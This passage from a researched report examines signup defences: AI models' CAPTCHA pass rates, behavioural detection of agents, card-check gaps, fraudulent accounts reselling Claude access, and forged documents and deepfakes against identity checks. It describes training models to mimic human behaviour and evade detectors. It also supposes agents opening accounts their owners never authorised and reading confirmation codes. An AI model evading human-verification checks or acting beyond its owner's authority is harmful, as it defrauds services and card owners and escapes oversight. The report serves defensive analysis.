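| Song and colleagues, answer only | June 2026 | 90.0% (Claude Opus 4.6) | – |
| Song and colleagues, answer and behaviour | June 2026 | 45.0% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | – |
| Zhang and colleagues | September 2026 | 71.7% (a small model trained on such puzzles) | 94.1% |
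| Ding and colleagues | November 2026 | 74.1% (GPT-6 Astra) | 94.1% |

Much of the variation comes from the tests themselves, starting with the choice of puzzles. In June, four of the eight models that Song and colleagues tested read distorted text without error, but none of the eight scored above 55.5% at clicking icons in the right order. A test with more text puzzles would have produced a higher average. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MirrorCAPTCHA*, tried to correct for this by surveying the CAPTCHAs on 2,095 real websites and weighting each kind by how often a visitor would meet it. On that measure, a small model trained for the purpose scored 9.4% higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

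A model's score also depends on the software that connects it to the web page. *CaptchaAgent* (2026) describes a system that reached 46.8% on Open CaptchaWorld with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The system scored 21 to 26 percentage points higher than a standard browser agent using the same models. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, one small untrained model averaged 56.6% on puzzles that submitted automatically, and at most 0.5% on those where it had to press a button to submit. It often failed to submit an answer, so its overall score is a poor measure of whether it could understand the pictures.

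Retries and time limits help explain the Roundtable results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never solved more than 47.1% of any one type of reCAPTCHA puzzle, but it passed 60% of trials because the researchers let it try several puzzles in each. GPT-5 passed only 28%, largely because it spent so long reasoning that the puzzles timed out. The test had only 75 trials, presumably 25 per model, so Claude's four-point lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro equals one trial.

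A model's score can also depend heavily on how much computation it uses. Ding and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the same 125 puzzles at several settings, and its score rose from 29.6% at the lowest to 74.4% at the highest. GPT-6 Astra reached 83.2% at its highest setting, though only in a single run.

These results make it hard to defend the puzzle as a barrier. Ding and colleagues describe the older CAPTCHA tests as "largely solved", and all nine models they compared did better on two sets of conventional puzzles, one of them Open CaptchaWorld, than on the new spatial ones. People still do better than any model on the spatial puzzles. But a website has to let people try again, and every retry helps software more than it helps people. If attempts were independent, a second attempt would raise the pass rate from 94.1% to 99.7% for a person and from 74.1% to 93.3% for a model, narrowing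 the gap from 20 points to about six.

New kinds of puzzle may keep software out only temporarily. A CAPTCHA company needs a program that generates endless new puzzles and checks the answers, and the same kind of program can produce training data for an AI model. Ding and colleagues raised a small model's score on their puzzles from 1.6% to 33.1% in this way, and Zhang and colleagues raised another's from 11.4% to 71.7%.

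A model's developer may have trained it not to solve CAPTCHAs, and these tests mostly don't measure the effect of that training. Ding and colleagues told every model it had permission to solve the puzzles, but Gemini 4 Argon still repeatedly refused in five of its attempts. An ordinary AI agent may therefore stop at a CAPTCHA it could have solved, but a fraudster can choose a model that doesn't refuse.

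### Does behaviour still give software away?

Companies that defend websites can reply that a correct answer was never meant to be enough, and Song and colleagues' results support them. On eight kinds of puzzle, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 88.0% of the time when only the answer counted, but 23.8% of the time when the researchers also required a plausible record of clicks and drags. GPT-5.4 fell from 65.8% to 26.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell less, from 71.3% to 45.0%, and ranked first under the stricter test.

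The researchers wrote these behavioural rules themselves and don't claim to have reproduced the systems that protect real websites. A commercial system with access to cookies and network addresses might catch more. The advantage they measured in June did not last long. By October, *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (Song, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reported that GPT-5.5 could pass up to 80% of puzzles with this kind of behavioural check.

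In *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) looked for more basic differences between people and machines. They gave 30 short tasks, including two CAPTCHAs, to 97 people and to three AI models, each of which completed the set 50 times. On the CAPTCHAs, people and models performed about equally well but clicked the squares in different patterns.

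On the 13 tasks where people and models scored alike, a program trained to tell them apart by their behaviour achieved an average AUC of 0.88. Given one random person and one random AI run, it would rate the person as more human 88% of the time. With task scores alone, the figure was 55%, little better than chance. Behaviour therefore helps distinguish people from AI, but a program that misranks about one pair in eight would be a poor signup check by itself. Depending on how strict its threshold was, it would either turn away many people or admit many agents.

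Training a model on human behaviour weakens this kind of detection. On three of the tasks, ordinary models' behaviour was between 1.07 and 1.65 standard deviations from the human average. A model trained to match human patterns on the task came within 0.22, but the distance grew to 0.66 on a task it had not trained on. A defender who keeps changing the task could therefore make such a model somewhat easier to detect. However, none of the three tasks was a CAPTCHA, and all of them used text instead of mouse movements.

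Three of the four authors work for a company called Proof of Human. The same three wrote Roundtable's test while building products to prove that a user is human. They have a commercial reason to find that puzzles are failing and that behaviour can still distinguish people from software. Their results are broadly consistent with those of Song and colleagues, who work at universities.

Mouse movements produced the most favourable result for defenders. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) reports a detector that identified every AI agent at each of five levels of effort to disguise them. It still caught every agent when the researchers removed typing and other signs of the task. They needed this test because the people in the study had not typed anything, so the detector could have learned only that typing indicates an agent. The detector also classifies AI agents separately from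 simpler bots, so a service using it could ask an agent to show which customer had sent it instead of refusing every agent.

Fraudsters have a stronger reason than most researchers to defeat these detectors. Arkose Labs, which helped Microsoft defend its signup page, says that Storm-1152 used AI to generate human-like behaviour after the first seizure, and tried to recruit AI engineers, including professors. Arkose sells protection against such attacks, and Microsoft published no measurements to support the claim, but the change would make commercial sense for a business that sold millions of accounts.

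### What CAPTCHAs cost people

The Irvine study is unusually good evidence about honest users, because it took place on a working signup page and the students didn't know anyone was timing them. It covered 3,625 people. The tick-box took 1.85 seconds on average, and a session with photographs took 10.3 seconds. People failed about 7% of the photograph puzzles, but they could try again, and only 19 of the 9,538 sessions ended in failure.

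The researchers estimated from solving times that new customers creating accounts got a photograph puzzle 24% of the time, compared with 11% for existing customers resetting passwords. In a survey afterwards, 40% of respondents called the photographs annoying, and fewer than 10% said the same of the tick-box.

These figures are probably optimistic for the wider population. The participants were mostly young, many of them studied computing, and the researchers had chosen reCAPTCHA's "easy" setting. The students also needed an account for their courses, whereas a shopper can leave, so the study can't show how many customers a business would lose by using the puzzles. Google might be able to provide better evidence, but its lawyers refused the researchers' request for data from the wider service.

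Searles and colleagues conclude that reCAPTCHA provides no security, and estimate that people have spent 819 million hours on it, work they value at $6.1 billion. The estimate assumes about 100 million users a day since 2010. It also implies nearly six seconds per session, though the average in their own study was 3.5. At 3.5 seconds, the total would be about 500 million hours.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the study measured people and did not test how many bots the CAPTCHA stopped. A free check that blocks only the crudest programs may still be worth having for a small website that few fraudsters target. It is harder to justify where accounts are valuable, since a fraudster can pay for answers while every honest customer still has to solve the puzzle.

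Harder puzzles would add to the burden. Participants in Ding and colleagues' test needed 33 seconds on average for the spatial tasks, about three times as long as the students spent on sessions with photographs. They still failed about one in 17, although they were researchers who knew what they were taking part in.

Blind people can't solve picture puzzles, so a website that wants to admit them has to offer an alternative, often a recording of spoken words or numbers. Software can attempt that alternative too. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023) cites work from 2017 in which researchers broke audio CAPTCHAs with off-the-shelf speech recognition.

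## What does asking for a payment card stop?

Most paying customers will have to give a card number eventually, so asking for one at signup takes them little extra time. Banks normally have to identify the people they issue cards to, and the service benefits from that check. A card requirement probably deters people who want thousands of accounts worth a few cents each, but it does less to protect accounts worth several dollars. There seem to be no published figures comparing abuse before and after a company introduced a card requirement.

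### How a card check works

AWS is testing a new signup process with a limited number of customers. The standard process always requires a card, but in the new one AWS only "might request payment information". If it does, it holds one dollar on the card for three to five days. Customers on the free plan pay nothing after that unless they upgrade.

When someone enters a card at signup, the service's payment company sends the details to the bank that issued the card, and the bank compares the security code, postcode and street address with its records. *Card verification checks*, a guide from the large payment company Stripe, advises businesses to look closely at any payment where the code or postcode doesn't match. But thieves use signup forms to find out which stolen card numbers still work, and according to Stripe's *Check if a card is valid without a charge*, the company sometimes has to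 leave out the code and postcode checks to avoid helping them.

The next step is a hold, or authorisation, in which the bank confirms that the card is active and reserves the money without paying it out. Braintree, another payment company, usually tries to authorise $0. If the bank or card network doesn't support that, Braintree authorises $1 and cancels it automatically. An applicant can therefore pass with a card that could never cover a month's bill. Stripe's *Free trial abuse* lists cards that stop working when the trial ends among the common forms of abuse.

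The bank may also ask the cardholder to approve the transaction, typically in its app or with a code sent by text message. This is the only step that involves the cardholder directly, and banks often skip it.

Finally, the service can check whether it has seen the card before. Stripe's *How can I detect duplicate cards or bank accounts?* explains that Stripe gives each card number a "fingerprint", which stays the same when the card's expiry date changes. A service can use it to refuse a second free trial on the same card. However, unrelated businesses get different fingerprints for the same card, so they can't use fingerprints to find cards they have in common. Only Stripe can see that someone has used the same card for trials with several of its customers.

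The table shows how three kinds of card fare at each step.

| Step | Stolen card | Prepaid or virtual card | Genuine card lent by its owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank compares the details | Passes if the thief also has the address and security code | Often passes, though the bank may have no address to compare | Passes |
| Small hold | Passes until the owner or bank cancels the card | Passes if the card has a dollar on it | Passes |
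| Bank asks the cardholder | Usually fails | Passes | Passes if the owner agrees |
| Service looks for earlier use | Fails only if someone has used the card there before | Passes, because each card has a new number | Fails if the owner has already signed up |

Some banks let one customer create many virtual cards, which are card numbers without a physical card, so a new card number doesn't always mean a new customer. Phone wallets cause a similar problem. Stripe's *The Card object* notes that Apple Pay and Google Pay may give the business a substitute number instead of the one on the card.

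A service can protect itself by refusing some kinds of card. Stripe tells businesses whether a card is credit, debit or prepaid, and treats a prepaid card, or one from a different country than the applicant's internet connection, as a warning sign. But many honest people use prepaid cards or sign up while travelling.

Rules about which types of card to accept don't help when the owner of a genuine card lends it to someone else. The card details match the bank's records, the money is there, and the owner will approve the payment if asked. The service knows who will pay, but someone else may be using the account.

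### What a delay is worth

A stolen card may work at signup, but weeks later the owner may notice the charge and dispute it, and the bank then takes the money back from the business. A furniture shop might still have time to cancel the delivery, but a company that rents out computers by the hour has already provided the computing time.

In a hypothetical case, a thief uses a stolen card to rent a server at $10 an hour, and the card's owner disputes the charge after two weeks. By then the thief has had $3,360 worth of computing and loses nothing if the payment later fails. Cloud providers that bill at the end of the month give the thief time to use the server even if nobody disputes a charge.

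On a free plan, the card's owner may never notice or dispute the one-dollar hold, because it disappears within days and no charge follows. A provider therefore can't conclude from a lack of complaints that the cards behind its free accounts are genuine.

### Miners and free computing

The best evidence about abuse of free accounts comes from cryptocurrency mining, running calculations on computers to earn digital coins. Mining on rented computers usually costs more than it earns, but it can be profitable if someone else pays.

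Morin (2022), in *The Discovery of a Massive Cryptomining Operation Leveraging GitHub Actions*, described a campaign that the security company Sysdig named PurpleUrchin. Sysdig found more than 30 accounts on the code-hosting site GitHub, 2,000 on Heroku, which runs apps for developers, and 900 on a similar service called Buddy. About ten weeks later, *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources*, by the security team Unit 42, reported more than 130,000 accounts, including 100,723 on Heroku. Unit 42 had obtained more than 250 gigabytes of the attackers' own data, which probably explains most of the difference. At the campaign's peak in November 2022, the attackers were opening three to five GitHub accounts a minute.

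Unit 42 also found unpaid bills on some accounts, and concluded that the group had used stolen or fake cards. This is plausible, but a prepaid card that ran out of money would also leave a bill unpaid. One of the largest unpaid bills was only $190. Unit 42 didn't report how many of the accounts had a card attached, and the GitHub signup it described involved a CAPTCHA and an emailed code but no card. The campaign is good evidence of how quickly one group can open accounts, but it gives little indication of how many a card check would have stopped.

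Sysdig's cost estimates are more useful for judging card checks. Morin valued the computing in each free GitHub account at $15 a month, and estimated that a miner would have to use about $103,000 of it to earn $137. The miner would need nearly 7,000 accounts for a month and would earn about two cents from each. A card check that added even three cents to the cost of an account would make this kind of mining unprofitable.

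The two-cent figure is rough. Morin's figures imply that the provider loses about $750 for every dollar the miner makes, but *Google’s Vertex AI Platform Gets Freejacked* (Clark, 2023), also from Sysdig, puts the loss at $53. At that rate, a $15 account would earn the miner 28 cents, so the miner could pay more for a card number and still profit.

Clark also reported that miners had automated trial signups despite card checks, in some cases with temporary card numbers, but gave no count of attempts or successes. The article's main case, an attack on Google's AI platform, isn't a clear test of a card requirement either, because the miner got in through free online courses that included access to Google's computers and may not have needed a card.

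GitLab, a competitor of GitHub, introduced a card requirement to stop cryptocurrency mining. GitLab (2021) reported a "massive uptick" in abuse of the free computing it offered for testing software. From 17 May 2021, new free users had to provide a valid credit or debit card, which GitLab checked with a one-dollar authorisation, before they could run code on its machines. The company called the rule "imperfect" but believed it would reduce abuse.

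GitLab's announcement contains no figures on cryptocurrency mining before the rule, and the later updates describe changes to the rule but give no results. Within a week, GitLab extended the requirement to people on free trials. Two months later, it capped free computing for new public projects. These additions suggest that the original rule left gaps. They would also make it hard to attribute any later fall in mining to the card requirement, as would the at least nine other fixes GitLab had released.

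GitLab has since narrowed the requirement. According to GitLab's *Identity verification*, every new user confirms an email address, but GitLab asks for a phone number only from users it considers medium risk or higher, and for a card only from those it considers high risk. It also refuses any card that a banned user has used. *Identity verification* doesn't explain why GitLab stopped asking everyone for a card. GitLab may have been losing honest users, or its risk scores may have caught most miners anyway.

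Heroku went further and stopped offering free accounts. In 2022 it announced that its staff were spending "an extraordinary amount of effort" on fraud and abuse of its free plans, and that it would begin shutting those plans down on 28 November. The cheapest plan for running an app would then cost $7 a month. Heroku didn't say how many accounts were abusive or estimate what they cost, but its complaint is easy to believe if one group really had opened more than 100,000 accounts there. Fraud may not have been the only reason for the change, because Heroku also wanted to concentrate on paying businesses.

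Charging $7 a month is a stricter test than holding one dollar, because the card has to keep working. The charge may also have led miners to move to other services. Unit 42's data show a sharp rise in the group's new GitHub accounts in November 2022, when Heroku began closing its free plans. The timing is consistent with miners moving from Heroku to GitHub, but Unit 42 saw only part of the operation, and Sysdig's report in late October could also have prompted the group to change its methods.

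### Why AI access is a harder problem

A new cloud account is now worth far more than two cents to a fraudster. AWS gives new customers $100 in credits at signup and up to $100 more for trying its services. Microsoft's cloud service offers $200 and Google's $300, according to InfoQ's *AWS Introduces New Risk-Free Account Plan with Enhanced Free Credits*. Customers can spend some of these credits on AI models, and fraudsters can resell the access.

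In August 2026, Okta, which sells login and signup software, described one such reseller. The reseller charged 5% to 15% of the official price for access to Anthropic's Claude models, and openly said that it bought accounts that came with new-customer credits. A configuration mistake revealed that it had 881 users. At those prices, $100 of credit would bring in $5 to $15, so a reseller, unlike a miner, could spend a dollar or two on a card for each account and still make money.

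Other evidence suggests the trade is large. Dekker (2026), in *How fraudulent AWS accounts feed a Claude distillation market*, traced Claude access resold at 6% of the official price to mass-created free AWS profiles. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* quotes an occupant of a Beijing office building who said that six of the building's roughly 30 tenants sold access to Claude.

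Some resellers avoid ordinary signup offers. Google requires a card for its standard credit, but Okta found a reseller that claimed to rely on startup credits, which can be worth up to $350,000 at Google. Startups have to apply for these credits, so preventing this abuse depends much more on whoever approves the applications than on a one-dollar card hold.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes fraud on a larger scale. Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distillation, which means training an AI model on the answers of a stronger one. It said they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Some access came through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned. Anthropic said fraudsters most often exploited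 its programmes for education, security research and startups, and it has tightened the checks on all three.

It isn't clear how many of these accounts had passed a card check. Many of their users may have paid in full. The accounts were fraudulent because Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and checking that a customer can pay won't necessarily reveal that the customer is ineligible. Cards were more useful after signup, when shared payment methods were among the signs that linked the DeepSeek accounts to one another. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's count of accounts, and the company also used the announcement to argue for limits on chip exports to China. By April 2026, Anthropic had decided to ask some new customers for an identity document and a live selfie, according to Okta.

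Stripe has data from many AI companies, but it also sells Radar, a tool for blocking fraudulent signups. Its figures use several different definitions of abuse:

- It told Every, a technology publication, that people opening multiple accounts made up about 7% of signups at AI companies.
- It attributes one in six registrations at AI companies to bad actors that it already knows.
- It found ten times as much attempted abuse at AI startups with instant free trials as at AI companies that sell to large businesses, as Stripe reported when it launched a tool against trial abuse.

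Stripe also says that businesses using Radar saw a 42% decrease in fraudulent free trials. This is the closest thing to a measured effect of asking for a card, but Radar uses many other signals. Businesses are also likely to buy such a tool when abuse is unusually high, so some of the decrease might have happened without it.

Even an accurate tool can turn away many legitimate users when it blocks millions of signups. Subscription Insider's *Stripe’s AI Commerce Launches Put New Pressure on Subscription Checkout* reports that Radar blocked 3.3 million risky signups at eight AI businesses in one month. Stripe claims that 95% of the trials Radar blocks are fraudulent, so 5% are legitimate. If the same rate applied to those signups, 165,000 of them would have been legitimate.

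### When an AI agent can pay

A valid card payment used to suggest that a person had typed in the number or at least agreed to the purchase. That is becoming less certain as people give AI agents their own means of payment, such as a virtual card with a spending limit or a token that lets the agent buy things without seeing the card number. Stripe's *Defend against customer abuse, from sign-up to usage* describes tokens that also carry risk information, such as the likelihood that the card is stolen. This information helps a business judge whether it will be paid, but not whether the card's owner knows about the account.

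Letting an agent pay with its owner's card causes little trouble for delegated accounts, because the owner wanted the account and will pay for it. But the agent could use the same card to open an account that nobody had authorised, and the bank would approve the payment if it was within the limit. The bank could ask the owner to confirm, though many people will give an agent a card so that they don't have to approve every purchase. If the agent can read its owner's messages, a correct confirmation code doesn't prove that the owner saw the request.

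Agents' cards also make repeat signups harder to interpret. A company whose 50 agents share one card may look like a fraudster claiming 50 free trials. If each agent has its own virtual card instead, the service can't use card numbers to tell the company from a fraudster with 50 virtual cards.

Digital currency payments don't need a bank. A person can use software to create a wallet, the equivalent of an account, without showing anyone an identity document. A payment from that wallet confirms that the money exists but doesn't identify who controls it. The resellers that Okta studied accept digital currencies, and many of them ask for no personal information. A cloud provider that did the same could avoid unpaid bills and disputed charges, because it would receive the money in advance and no bank could take it back. But it would lose the link to an identified person that a bank card usually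 provides.

Spending limits can reduce the harm, though they don't identify who opened the account. AWS lets customers on the paid plan in its new signup process set a monthly limit for each project. This protects an owner whose agent spends too much, but it offers little protection against an agent that opened the account itself, because whoever controls the account chooses the limit.

### Who has no card

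GitLab's rule caused problems for people who had no intention of mining. In *Preventing Crypto Mining abuse on SaaS*, a discussion on the company's forum, a student without a credit or debit card said that contacting the sales team, the suggested alternative, was "daunting". Someone who taught programming to people from "economically unstable countries" said that the learners had no cards and apparently could no longer use GitLab's free web hosting. Another user had a debit card, but GitLab charged and refunded the dollar and never verified the account.

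Nobody can tell from a few forum posts how many people the rule excluded, and those who left wouldn't have posted. As a compromise, one user proposed giving 60 minutes of free computing a month to people without a card and 400 to people with one. This would have let beginners try the service while leaving very little for miners, who could expect to earn only a cent or two from GitHub's entire monthly allowance of 2,000 minutes.

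Not having a card can be a bigger problem where other checks aren't available. GitLab's phone check doesn't cover 15 countries and territories, including Indonesia, Pakistan and Vietnam. The company advises people there to verify a credit card instead, or to contact support.

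## Can forged documents and faked faces pass an identity check?

A service can ask for a passport or driving licence, along with a photo or video of the applicant's face, to find out who is applying. A CAPTCHA or an ordinary phone code can't establish that. In US government tests, the best products caught about 99% of forged documents and 98% or more of faked faces. Most products fell well short of that, and a few rejected more than half of the honest applicants. Even a perfect product would not stop a real person from passing the check and then handing the account to somebody else.

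### The steps of a remote check

The applicant photographs an identity document, usually with a phone. Software identifies the type of document, reads the text, and checks for signs of forgery, such as a wrong typeface or a date of birth that doesn't match the coded lines at the foot of a passport. The applicant then takes a selfie, which the software compares with the portrait on the document. A liveness check looks for signs that the camera is pointing at a printed photo, a screen or a mask. Passive liveness checks analyze an ordinary picture or video, while active ones require an action, such as blinking or turning the head. If the result is inconclusive, the company may send the case to a human reviewer.

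The document inspection should catch a forgery, the face comparison should catch someone using a stolen document, and the liveness check should catch a thief who holds up a picture of the document's owner. But a forger who puts their own portrait on a fake document only has to get past the document inspection, because the face in front of the camera is real and matches the portrait.

Most modern passports and many national identity cards also contain a chip that a phone can read. The issuing government stores the holder's details and portrait on the chip, with a digital signature that only someone with the government's secret key can produce. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if a forger changes even one letter of the name. This is stronger evidence than a photograph of the document, where software has to estimate whether a slightly blurred hologram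 looks right.

A copied chip would still carry a valid signature, so many chips can also prove they are originals by answering a random challenge with a key that never leaves the chip. Reading the chip doesn't show who is holding the passport, so the service still has to compare faces. Requiring a chip would exclude people whose documents don't have one, including most people whose only document is a US driving licence.

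The US government's digital identity guidelines define three levels of assurance. A remote check like the one described here can reach the second. The third requires a trained examiner to deal with the applicant directly, at a site or kiosk the examiner's organisation controls, and to record a biometric such as a fingerprint or face. In a remote check, the applicant controls the phone and the lighting, and may also control the software that sends the picture.

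### Forged documents

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has run two rounds of tests on these products. In the first round, in 2023 and 2024, it tested 12 products on 1,000 genuine state identity cards and 1,000 fakes. DHS didn't release detailed results, but Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that DHS advised buyers to choose products with error rates below 10%, and that the US guidelines include this advice.

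Seven products took part in the second round in 2025. DHS set a minimum standard and a stricter goal for each kind of error. Only one product met all the minimum standards, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. Microblink has since identified itself as the vendor and reports that its software accepted 0.88% of the fakes and rejected 3.15% of the genuine documents. Another product rejected only 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of fakes. The worst rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted more than 10% of fakes, so fakes passed at least three times as often as genuine documents did.

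DHS publishes the results under anonymous labels, and only vendors that did well have a reason to identify themselves. A service that uses another vendor's product may have no way to find out how it performed. The 2025 test also used licences from only two states, Maryland and California. A company that accepts documents from dozens of countries has a harder job, and results in the first round already varied with the issuing state and the phone used to photograph the card.

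A forger can target remote checks without making a physical card, because the service only sees a picture. The website OnlyFake sold such pictures, and its operator, Yurii Nazarenko, pleaded guilty. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, calls the case one of the first prosecutions over digital fake identity documents in *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty*. Truță (2026) reports in *Creator of ‘OnlyFake’ Pleads Guilty in $1.2 Million Digital ID Fraud Scheme* that the site produced more than 10,000 documents between 2021 and 2024, including driving licences for all 50 states and passports for about 56 other countries. Customers could choose between a scan and a realistic photograph of the document. Nazarenko agreed to forfeit about $1.2 million. According to Law360's *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail*, the judge considered the year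 he had already spent in jail sufficient punishment.

The prosecution established how many documents the site sold, but not how many passed identity checks. In early 2024, the news site 404 Media reported that OnlyFake charged $15 per document and that one of its pictures, of a British passport, had passed a cryptocurrency exchange's identity check. At that price, 10,000 documents would have brought in only $150,000, an eighth of the sum Nazarenko forfeited, so the site may have sold far more than 10,000 or charged some customers more.

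If OnlyFake's $15 pictures did as well as the DHS fakes, a forger would spend roughly $109 on about seven attempts to get past the product that accepted 13.8% of fakes. Getting past Microblink's product would take about 114 attempts and roughly $1,700. Even $109 is far more than the $5 to $15 that a reseller of AI access could make from $100 of free cloud credit, so a document check that misses one fake in seven might still end that business.

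That estimate depends heavily on the price of a forgery. Someone who uses an image generator pays almost nothing for each extra forgery and can keep trying unless the service limits attempts or notices the same face in repeated applications. The attempts aren't independent, since a forgery that passes once will probably pass again at every service that uses the same verification product. Nobody seems to have published error rates for documents made with the image generators of 2026, which is a serious gap because OnlyFake's production ended in 2024.

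### Faked faces

Comparing a selfie with a portrait is the most reliable step. In the 2025 round, 16 products compared selfies and documents from about 1,600 volunteers, using three phone models. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that ten products met all the minimum standards. The vendor Paravision had the fewest false matches, 26 in nearly 8 million comparisons between different people, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. But three products rejected more than half of the genuine pairs, and some products had trouble even cropping the portrait from the photo of the card.

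Arun Vemury, a senior adviser at DHS, attributes face matching's lead over the other steps to decades of government testing. In HSToday's *Facial Recognition Tech Challenges Are Accelerating Long-Term Results, S&T Says*, he points out that the government reported the results to developers, while document and liveness products have had much less of this feedback. If that is the reason, the other steps may improve quickly now that DHS tests them too.

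Most of those 8 million comparisons paired people at random, but a thief with a collection of stolen documents can choose one whose owner looks like them. When DHS compared people from the same demographic group, the median product made about 11 times as many false matches, and only seven of the 16 kept the rate acceptably low. Shufti, one of the better vendors, reported 50 false matches in 250,000 such comparisons, or one in 5,000. At that rate, a thief would need to look unusually like the document's owner, and would probably do better to attack the liveness check with a picture of the owner.

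Liveness products vary more. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports results for 18 of them, and only two seem to have met every minimum standard. One, a passive product from Paravision, missed 1.7% of attacks, rejected fewer than 0.5% of real faces and took 2.3 seconds. The other, an active product from Idemia Public Security, missed 3.3% of attacks, rejected 4.8% of real faces and took 23 seconds.

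A third product missed no attacks but rejected about 6% of real people, one percentage point more than DHS allowed. Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* names its vendor as Identy.io. A bank might prefer this product to the two that met every standard, since a fraudulent account can harm the bank far more than a second attempt harms an honest customer. Biometric Update also reports that one product in the first round had an error rate of 88% on attacks with screens and printed photos, although the median was 2%.

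Whether a check catches a fake face depends as much on the kind of fake as on the product. Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, tested 82 passive programs from 45 developers for NIST, using about 20,000 images of attacks and 21,000 of real faces. Several programs caught every printed photo and screen while wrongly flagging only 1% of real faces. But at the same setting, the best program missed 13% of one kind of attack, which NIST kept secret so that developers couldn't prepare for it. To catch 99% of those attacks, a program would have had to wrongly flag at least 20% of real faces. The programs are now three years old, but a vendor's claim to stop "all" attacks still covers only the kinds that someone has tested.

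Neither NIST nor DHS tested liveness products against injection attacks, the type people now most associate with deepfakes (realistic fake pictures or videos made with AI). In an injection attack, software feeds a digital image or video straight into the identity check as if it had come from the camera. Ngan and colleagues distinguish this from a presentation attack, in which someone shows the camera a photo, screen or mask. An injected video has no paper edges or screen glare for a liveness product to detect, so the service has to verify that the picture came from a real camera, which is difficult on a phone or computer that the attacker controls.

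In November 2024, the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network warned banks about deepfakes. It said criminals had opened accounts with identities apparently produced by generative AI, and that banks had been reporting more suspected deepfakes since 2023. This confirms that some of these attacks succeed, but the pass rate can't be calculated from the banks' reports because they include only the cases banks notice. Reports may also have increased partly because bank staff learned what to look for.

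### Real people who lend their identities

A fraudster can avoid forging anything by paying someone to complete the identity check with their own document and then hand over the password. The document is genuine, the face matches it, and a live person is in front of the camera, so every step gives the correct result.

The best-documented examples involve North Korea's remote workers, though they were applying for jobs, not accounts. In November 2025, the US Justice Department announced guilty pleas from three American men who had let IT workers abroad use their identities to get jobs at US companies. Two of the men took drug tests in the workers' place. An in-person drug test is harder to fake than a selfie, but these tests didn't reveal who would be doing the work. One of the three men, a soldier at the time, received more than $51,000, and the other two received about $3,450 and $4,500.

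Other North Korean workers have used people's identities without their consent. In July 2025, a US court sentenced Christina Chapman of Arizona to eight and a half years in prison for helping such workers get jobs at more than 300 companies, in a scheme that used the stolen identities of 68 Americans. A good face comparison might have stopped some of those applications, but it could not have stopped the three men who took part willingly. North Koreans interested in forged documents also approached OnlyFake's creator, according to *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin* (Cox, 2026).

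There seem to be no reliable figures on how many accounts people open for others in this way, or what they charge per account. The payments in the Justice Department case covered help that lasted much longer than one selfie, so they were probably far higher than the price of opening one account.

Lenders are harder to use in bulk than SIM cards because each has only one face. A service that compares every new face with those of its existing customers can limit each lender to one account, so a fraudster who wants a thousand accounts there has to recruit a thousand people. But a lender can still sign up at many unrelated services. The service must also keep a database of its customers' faces to make these comparisons.

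A service can also ask for a new selfie later, such as before a large purchase. This will catch someone who bought the account and has lost touch with the person who lent their identity, but a lender who is still being paid can take another selfie. If the fraud is discovered, investigators have a real name to start from. That gives people a reason not to lend their identities, provided they understand what they are agreeing to and live somewhere the police can reach them.

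An unauthorised AI agent could get an account through a lender in the same way, and the service's records would show an ordinary verified customer.

### Honest people who fail

The best evidence on false rejections comes from a study for the US General Services Administration. Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024), in *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*, asked 3,991 people to go through five commercial products with their own phones and identity cards. The best product rejected 10.5% of them, three others rejected between 14% and 16%, and the worst rejected 53.1%.

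If 20 of 1,000 applicants are fraudsters and the best of the five products catches them all, it will also reject about 103 honest people, or about five for each fraudster. Biometric Update's *Remote selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans* calls the assumption that rejected applicants are fraudulent a fundamental problem.

The true rejection rates may be higher, because the study left out people who quit before trying all five products, and those people may have been less comfortable with the technology. However, a service can let rejected people try again or send their cases to a human reviewer. The study didn't report how well the products caught fraud, so the product with the fewest false rejections wasn't necessarily the best.

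One product rejected Black participants, and participants with the darkest skin, significantly more often than its average of 15.8%. Another rejected Asian American and Pacific Islander participants significantly less often than its average. The researchers described two of the five products as equitable, but this only means that any differences could have been due to chance. One product rejected 14.3% of participants on average, and a group's rate could have reached 22.2% before the researchers called it inequitable. They did not identify which step caused the differences.

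Older people also fail more often. In the first DHS round, active liveness products rejected 9% of people aged 18 to 45 and 20% of those aged 46 or over, according to Biometric Update. The instructions that active products give may be part of the reason, since passive products, which don't ask people to do anything, worked more consistently. Paravision, which sells a passive product and so has an interest in the comparison, says DHS again found higher error rates among older people for some active products in 2025.

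The New Zealand Department of Internal Affairs' *Identity Check Bias Evaluation Test Report* describes a more encouraging result. In a test with 148 volunteers, the liveness check accepted everyone and the face comparison rejected 0.7%, which is one person. The report found no significant differences between groups, although no difference could be significant with a single rejection. The test is good evidence that the system works for most people, but it was too small to show whether it works equally well for everyone.

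Lighting and phone model can matter more than any of these group differences. In *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) tested nine passive liveness products on pictures of 634 volunteers, taken with three models of phone. The vendors had set their products to reject 1% of real faces. The table shows the percentage that four of the products actually rejected, on whichever phone gave the worst result.

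| Product | Office light, staff helping | Good light, nobody helping | Near darkness, staff helping |
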